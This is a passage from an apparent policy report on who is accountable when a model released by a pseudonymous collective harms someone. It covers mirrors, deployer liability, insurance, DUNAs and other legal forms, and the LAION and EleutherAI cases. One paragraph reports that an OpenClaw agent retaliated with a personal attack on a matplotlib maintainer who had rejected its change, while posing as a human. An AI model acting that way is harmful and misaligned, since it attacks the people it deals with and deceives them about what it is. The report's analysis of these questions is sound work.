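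Wang and colleagues found that a mass migration of uploads to CivArchive had already taken place the day after the April rule change. CivArchive has no published content policy. It mainly keeps descriptions of models and links to files stored elsewhere, so deleting an entry there would not delete the model. Of all the models in the study, 40.76% had mirrors on other sites, and 11.99% remained available after the original site had banned them. These figures cover anything that at least one major site restricted, not only illegal material, and they count versions and copies separately.

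Some model authors put sensitive words in a model's description so that other sites with strict moderation will reject unauthorized copies. An automatic filter may therefore block a harmless model.

Removal can reduce harm even if determined users still find a copy. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites piracy research which found that removing illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The paper also compares versions 1 and 2 of the image model Stable Diffusion. The developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. Anyone willing to make the effort could have trained it further on such images, but Civitai users published only 186 sexual models based on it, compared with 37,075 based on version 1. Version 2 was less popular overall, but the proportion of sexual models was also lower.

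### The business that deploys the model

Unlike the hosting site, the app company decided to give patients medical advice. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that each participant should answer for the decisions it controls. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for running websites, and does not think its developers are responsible when someone uses it for fraud. He would make model developers responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for showing where a file came from and that nobody has altered it, businesses for how their products use a model, and users for deliberate misuse.

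On this view, the app company should have required a pharmacist to approve every dose or stopped the app from recommending doses. The hosting site would have narrower duties than under Choi's proposal, because it would not have to test a model's medical knowledge.

Hilbert reaches a similar result by tracing human decisions through five stages: choosing what the model should optimize, then training, deploying, querying and monitoring it. Responsibility depends on how specific each decision was and how foreseeable the harm was. Offering medical advice was a more specific decision than training a general model, so the app company would bear more of the blame than the maintainers. Hilbert concedes that the law still lacks a good way to divide liability when many people build one system.

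The cases do not all place responsibility on the deployer. In a job applicant's lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software for screening candidates, a court ruled in 2024 that the claim could proceed on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. Hilbert cites the case as one in which a court held a deploying company liable, but the ruling did not decide liability. Air Canada is a clearer example of a deployer held liable. The same year, a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

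A deployer that has control may still be unable to pay, but even a bankrupt company may have had liability insurance. California requires policies that cover physical injuries to remain in force if the policyholder goes bankrupt, and a claimant who wins a judgment can sue the insurer directly. The patient's lawyer should ask for the app company's policy before spending months looking for the maintainers. The policy may have a low limit, though, and some insurers now exclude losses caused by generative AI.

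### When there is no one to blame

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. They define accountability as having to explain one's conduct to a body, such as a court, that can judge it and impose consequences. They identified 20 conditions that can prevent this, based on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals.

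Some conditions are harder to remove than others. An organization can remove some by putting a named person in charge, while others require new laws or different commercial incentives. The hardest arise when people blame the AI itself, because software cannot understand punishment or feel remorse. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that in those cases governments can only move accountability to a human, regardless of fault, or contain the problem by restricting where people use the system. The EU's product liability rules take the first approach by making the seller of an app pay for defects in its free components. A ban on using the system for dosing advice without a pharmacist's approval would take the second.

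Nguyen and colleagues tested their list of 20 conditions on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its own through a user's computer and online accounts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had an invented identity that made it look human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues used three public sources to detect 17 of the 20 conditions.

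That total overstates how hopeless the case was. Some of the questions, such as whether the software is a legal person, have the same answer for every AI system. The researchers also counted the liability disclaimer in OpenClaw's licence several times, although it would not bind an outsider the agent had attacked. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the score.

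A model collective is not at the impossible end of their scale, because people decided to publish the model. If those people are hidden, holding them accountable is a practical problem that a subpoena or a host's identity check might solve. Until they are identified, the patient's best hope is still to shift the cost to a business she can find.

### Withdrawing the example collective's model

Suppose a regulator wants to stop people from using the example collective's model but cannot identify the maintainers. Stopping the apps and inference providers that offer the model would probably prevent more use than deleting the download page, because most people would use the model through those services. It is too large for a good consumer graphics card, which holds 24 to 32 gigabytes. At two bytes for each of its 70 billion weights, the file takes up 140 gigabytes, and even a version compressed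 to a quarter of that size needs about 35.

| Who acts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| App company | the app's medical advice | every other use |
| Inference providers | use by most people without powerful computers | copies on users' own machines |
| Hosting site | downloads from the best-known page | mirrors, compressed versions and peer-to-peer copies |
| Payment firm | card payments for access | free use and payments in tokens |

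Deleting the page would also affect some businesses that already use the model, because many programs download the weights from the hosting site when installed on a new machine. Those installations would fail until the business found another copy. An order like the one in the Ooki case could require American hosts to delete the file if they refused.

The site could find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, but a compressed version has a different fingerprint. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 8,164 compressed redistributions on Hugging Face of models without their safeguards, against 3,471 originals. To find compressed versions, the site would have to search by name and description, which anyone can change.

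Pressure from payment firms would achieve little against this collective, because it gives the model away and keeps its treasury in tokens. Card companies had power over Civitai because the site needed income to pay for its servers.

An American court order would not reach a mirror on a Chinese site such as ModelScope, and the Digital Services Act would apply only if the site offered its services in the EU. The peer-to-peer copies have no host. A regulator could ask internet providers to cut off the people sharing them, but the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling for Cox gives American providers little reason to agree.

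If the pharmacist had written to the app company, the inference providers and the hosting site on the same day, and all of them had acted, the patient would not have received the dangerous answer. But someone with the model file and several expensive graphics cards could still get the same answer years later.

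## Giving the collective a legal form

The injured patient had to pursue hosts and app companies because no registered body was responsible for the example collective's model. The maintainers could have set one up before the release. A registered body can sign contracts, buy insurance and receive court papers in its own name, and its creditors normally cannot claim the members' savings. It also gives a regulator an address to write to, so officials may want to require registration.

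### Five forms

LAION is an *eingetragener Verein* (e.V.), a German registered association. A charitable corporation in the United States is similar, but it can have directors and no members. A foundation is a fund with a board and a purpose but no members, so it suits a rich donor better than it suits a group of 45 volunteers with $200,000 in tokens.

A fiscal host is an existing charity that holds money and signs contracts for projects that don't want to set up their own. The Software Freedom Conservancy does this for dozens of free-software projects. In the fullest arrangement, the project becomes part of the host, which owns its property and is responsible for its debts. In a lighter one, the host only passes on grants, and the project remains an unregistered group. A host can close. The Open Collective Foundation, which served more than 600 American groups, announced in February 2024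 that it would dissolve by the end of the year, and all of them had to move their money.

Since 2021 Wyoming has also offered a limited liability company for DAOs. It is the only one of the five forms that lets members share profits. The company dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action, which could happen to a group that publishes one model and then becomes inactive. In 2024 the state added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA.

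| Form | Minimum members | Shield for members | Who receives court papers | Limits on paying members | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German e.V. | seven to register | yes | any board member | if charitable, no profit shares, but reasonable pay for work | the board members' names and the association's rules |
| US charitable corporation | none, but one to three directors, depending on the state | yes | a registered agent | no profit shares, but reasonable pay | the agent, usually the directors, and a tax return that gives top salaries at larger charities |
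| Fiscal host | none | only if the project becomes part of the host | the host's agent | the host's own rules | the host's filings and sometimes the project's accounts |
| Wyoming DAO company | one | yes | a registered agent | none; members can share profits | the company's name, its agent and an identifier for its smart contract |
| DUNA | 100 | yes | an agent if it has appointed one, otherwise an administrator or, failing that, a member | no dividends, but reasonable pay | possibly nothing |

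None of these five legal forms protects people from the consequences of their own carelessness, so the maintainer who ignored the alarming test results would be exposed to liability under all of them. Registering afterwards also does not cancel a debt that members already owe.

The five maintainers would need two more people to found a German association. Joining a fiscal host would probably be quicker, if one were willing to take on a model that gives medical answers.

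### How a DUNA works

Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) lets a group form a DUNA in four steps:

1. At least 100 members agree on a common non-profit purpose. They can do this in writing or simply through their conduct.
2. They choose to form under the act, and their rules name the place of formation. The rules can include smart contracts and the results of past votes.
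3. They decide who belongs. If the rules are silent, anyone who acquires a voting token becomes a member and leaves by disposing of all their tokens.
4. They may appoint administrators to sign contracts and carry out votes, but they don't have to.

A decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) is a legal entity that can own property, sue and be sued. It can run a business if the profits go to its purpose. It cannot pay dividends, but it can pay members reasonably for their work, including for voting, and can buy back their voting tokens if its rules allow. When it closes, it must first pay its debts. The members then divide the remaining property in proportion to their votes, unless the DUNA's rules or another law send it elsewhere. Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), in force since 1 July, clarified that federal law can also direct where the property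 goes. Money from customers could therefore still reach token holders through a buyback or a closure, so a DUNA is more like a business than the word "nonprofit" suggests.

A claimant may have trouble serving court papers on a DUNA because it doesn't have to appoint an agent to receive them, although the filing fee is only $5. It also doesn't have to have administrators or keep a list of members. If a pseudonymous group did none of these, the claimant would again have to ask a judge for permission to serve papers through a chat box. A state that wants to hold collectives accountable through this legal form should require them to appoint an agent.

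The headcount could also cause trouble. The example collective has 45 maintainers and named contributors, so it would need at least 55 of its 200 computing donors. Lending a processor does not make someone a member. The donors would need a say in choosing administrators or setting policy. If all 200 accounts received a vote, the collective would appear to have 245 members. But if one person ran 150 of those accounts, it would really have

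45 + 50 + 1 = 96.

A DUNA that drops below 100 members normally becomes an ordinary nonprofit association if it meets that form's requirements. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, an ordinary association needs only two members and has a similar liability shield. But the conversion rule is written for groups that shrink, so a group that never had 100 members would have to persuade a court to treat it the same way.

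Few groups have adopted the DUNA. Nouns DAO (2025), which auctions a digital collectible every day and gives its owner one vote, told Wyoming legislators that it had adopted a DUNA in early 2024, although the act did not take effect until that July. Uniswap Foundation's *Establish Uniswap Governance as "DUNI," a Wyoming DUNA* (2025) proposed the same change to Uniswap's token holders on 31 August 2025, and they approved it. The Uniswap Foundation wanted an entity that could sign contracts, hire service providers and deal with taxes, and it described the liability protection only as "intended". The plan set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for taxes and legal defence.

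Uniswap Foundation's *DUNI* predicted that Uniswap would be the largest DAO to become a DUNA. Blockworks' *Did crypto just have its LLC moment?* noted at the time that most DAOs had preferred a Cayman Islands company, a Swiss foundation or no legal form at all. No well-known model collective appears to have become a DUNA, and no court appears to have ruled on the DUNA's liability shield. A California judge might respect the shield for a group that gives its model away but be more sceptical of one that sells access and spends the income buying back its members' tokens.

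### The photographer who sued LAION

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset, as PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports. He asked LAION to remove them, and it replied that it had no copies, only a database of links. Kneschke sued in Hamburg over one photograph, seeking an order against further copying. LAION's name and board were in a public register, so he did not have to find out who was behind the dataset before suing.

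CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of the Federal Court of Justice's press release, describes how LAION built the dataset. LAION took web addresses and picture descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded each picture, and used software to check whether the description matched. If it did, LAION included the address and description in its dataset, but not the picture. The finished dataset had 5.85 billion entries. Kneschke objected to the temporary download, which LAION made in the second half of 2021 from a photo agency whose website prohibited access by bots.

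German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to extract information. Section 44b of the Copyright Act lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Section 60d is for non-commercial scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's case in September 2024 under the research exception. According to Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg*, it did not have to decide whether the general exception also applied. The appeal court decided that the general exception did apply. According to its press release of 10 December 2025, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the court accepted the agency's ban on bots as Kneschke's own opt-out because he sold his pictures through the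 agency. But the ban was in ordinary prose, and he had not shown that a machine could have read it in 2021.

The appeal judges also agreed that LAION was doing research, because building the dataset was a methodical step towards later knowledge. It still counted as research even though commercial developers could use the dataset, since no company had a decisive influence over LAION. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* links this result to LAION's status as a non-commercial association with a research purpose. Registration was helpful evidence of that status but not essential, because section 60d also protects individual researchers with no commercial aim. A group that paid its members in tradable tokens would find the same argument harder to make, even if it were registered.

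Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means evaluating large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, since it produced new information about whether the picture and caption matched.

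Koch explained that his court must refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, thought a referral was likely, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date. If the judges refer the case, a final ruling could be years away.

An adviser to the Luxembourg court has taken a view that would help LAION. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's 3 November opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar thought the general mining exception usually covers AI training if the developer had lawful access to the works. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Szpunar also considered the questions about training inadmissible, because nobody had shown that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

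### Abuse images among the links

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published the investigation that found child abuse images through the same dataset. Its researchers used LAION's safety scores to find suspicious entries, then compared the linked pictures with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. They identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them.

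LAION withdrew the dataset at once but took eight months to publish a cleaned version, in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints, so LAION could find matches without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million. These included the 1,008 cases the Stanford researchers had confirmed.

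An anonymous group could have deleted the same links, but child-protection organizations would have been wary of giving such lists to people whose names they did not know. LAION also had to explain itself under its own name, and it still existed eight months later to finish removing the links. But its legal form did not prevent the failure. A check against the same lists in 2021 might have caught many of the images before anyone else downloaded the links, though comparing fingerprints finds only images that investigators already know about.

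### EleutherAI before and after it incorporated

At the end of 2020, EleutherAI's volunteers published the Pile, 825 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources for training language models. One source, Books3, contained about 197,000 books taken from a pirate library. EleutherAI had not yet incorporated, so an author who objected would have had to sue the individuals who assembled the data.

The organizers announced the non-profit EleutherAI Institute in March 2023, with money from companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. That October, Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and several other authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the new institute over Books3 in federal court in New York. The Pile, which included Books3, had been released nearly three years earlier, before the institute existed.

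A new organization does not normally inherit its founders' debts unless it agreed to take them on or merely continues the old group. EleutherAI kept its name, leaders and projects when it became an institute, so the plaintiffs could have argued that it was the same group. They dropped the institute before the court decided the question, and by January 2024 their amended complaint named only Bloomberg. If the institute had not existed, the plaintiffs might have sued the volunteers instead, so the case does not necessarily show that incorporating attracts lawsuits over earlier work.

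The institute could also do things that were difficult for a group organized on a chat server, such as hiring researchers and signing grant agreements. In June 2025, it and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Checking the rights to that much text is slow work that paid staff make easier, though the institute's legal form did not require anyone to do it.

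### Six jobs to assign before release

A collective can assign the following jobs to named people whether or not it registers:

1. **Contact for authorities.** One person and a deputy read a published address and accept court papers. If the collective has a registered agent, the agent forwards everything to them.
2. **Release approval.** Two maintainers read the test results and any open warnings, then sign the release and write down why they approved it. At least one has proved their identity to the group.
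3. **Training-data summary.** One maintainer records each dataset, its source and its licence while training is under way. The EU AI Act requires a public summary even from most open projects.
4. **Incident reports.** One person collects complaints, decides within a day whether to warn users, and notifies the authorities when a law requires it.
5. **Record of contributors.** A lawyer or fiscal host holds the legal names of everyone who can approve a release. For other people, account names and a note of what they supplied are enough. The holder discloses a legal name only if a court orders it.
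6. **Insurance.** A treasurer buys a policy and tells the others what it excludes.

The second job might have saved the patient's liver. The maintainer who ignored the alarming test results published the model alone. A second signatory would have had to read those results too, and might have insisted on a warning. The fifth job would have spared the patient months of subpoenas.

People may hesitate to volunteer for these jobs, because a named approver is the easiest person to sue and anyone who takes on a safety task can be liable for doing it carelessly. The collective should therefore promise to cover their legal costs and insure them. The Wyoming Legislature allows a DUNA to do both, and the insurance can cover liabilities that the DUNA could not lawfully pay itself. The DUNA can also pay a member's lawyer during a case, provided that disinterested members approve first and the member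 promises to repay the money if they turn out not to qualify.

A small group can combine several of the jobs, but the person who most wants to publish should not be the only one who approves the release.

### A registered body with no money

Critics of these forms can object that a registered body with no assets protects its members from liability but can't pay the people it harms. Suppose the maintainers form a Wyoming DAO company, leave $5,000 in it and keep the $200,000 treasury in a separate wallet. If the patient wins $900,000 against the company, she collects only the $5,000, about half of one per cent of the award.

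The objection is strongest for groups that share profits, because forming a company takes away the patient's claim against the maintainers as partners. In California, members of a volunteer group that gives its model away are already protected from such claims, so if the group registers, the patient loses nothing and gains an address where she can serve court papers.

Courts can sometimes disregard the company and make the people behind it pay. In a 1961 California Supreme Court case, a girl had drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets, and her parents could not collect their judgment. The court was prepared to hold a director personally liable because the company's capital had been "trifling", though it ruled that his estate could first contest the negligence claim. The patient would make the same argument about the $5,000. If the maintainers had moved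 the treasury out of the company to avoid paying her, she could also ask a court to reverse the transfer.

Judges are reluctant to make the people behind a legal entity pay its debts. In 1966 New York's highest court heard the case of a man injured by a taxi. The taxi's owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The court held that his companies' lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay, and thought the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. It is harder still to make the people behind a non-profit pay, since nobody owns it or takes out the profits. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make an insolvent association's members pay its debts, even assuming it had done more business than a non-profit association should.

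Compulsory insurance would be more dependable. If an insurer put the chance of a $900,000 claim at 1% a year, the expected cost would be

1% × $900,000 = $9,000 a year,

and the premium would be somewhat higher. The example collective could afford that for a while. German law also lets a victim sue a compulsory liability insurer directly when the insured is insolvent or has disappeared, which is exactly the patient's difficulty with pseudonymous maintainers.

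But insurers may not sell such a policy, because they have almost no record of claims against open models from which to set a price. Many liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A collective that disbands stops paying premiums, but its weights stay in circulation and could injure someone five years later. Legislators would have to require a policy that covers later claims, or accept that the protection runs out.

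A bond avoids part of this problem. A bank or insurer guarantees a fixed sum, pays it to an injured person who wins a judgment, and then recovers it from the collective. The guarantee can last for a set number of years after the release, whatever happens to the group. However, the issuer will usually want collateral, so a $200,000 bond could tie up the whole treasury, and it would still leave the patient $700,000 short.

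Lawmakers could also attach conditions to the shield. California gives unpaid directors and officers of charitable corporations special protection from liability for negligence only if the organization has liability insurance or has made a reasonable effort to get it. A similar rule for model collectives could require a registered agent, a named release approver and a treasury held in the group's own name. If the group did not meet these conditions, the people who controlled the release should lose the protection, but donors and translators should keep it. A group that no insurer would cover could still qualify by showing that it had tried to get insurance.

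### Whom compulsory registration would exclude

Requiring every group to register would cause a different kind of harm. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend doesn't need a board or annual filings. A programmer under a repressive government may be safe only while anonymous, and a public register would reveal their name. Many collectives start as a conversation among strangers, as EleutherAI did. If its founders had needed seven signatures and a set of rules in July 2020, they might not have started it.

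In the United States, a broad requirement could also be unconstitutional. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining a civil rights organization's membership list because members had reason to fear reprisals. In 2002 it struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door. A collective would cite both cases, but it would first have to show that publishing weights is speech or that its members face real danger. Requiring a collective to name one agent is also much less intrusive than requiring it to hand over a membership list.

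Registration would probably not catch the worst offenders either. The seller of WormGPT would have ignored the requirement, and whoever created the false identity Jia Tan could also have registered a company under a false director's name.

Officials can get most of the benefit with a narrower requirement. They could leave small projects alone and require any group that releases a large model, or charges for one, to name an agent who accepts court papers and can reach the people who approve releases. The European Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations would be a workable starting point for defining a large model. Training at that scale costs about $112,000 at the rental price used earlier, while a commercial agent usually charges no more than a few hundred dollars a year. Contributors could stay pseudonymous, and the group could choose its own legal form or have none.

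Groups would still need a reason to comply, since a regulator can't fine members it can't locate. Hosting sites could refuse to publish a large model whose page names no agent, and the law could reserve the liability shield for groups that have one. Some groups would move to peer-to-peer downloads instead, but they would lose most potential business users, because few companies want to build a product on a model with nobody to contact when it fails.
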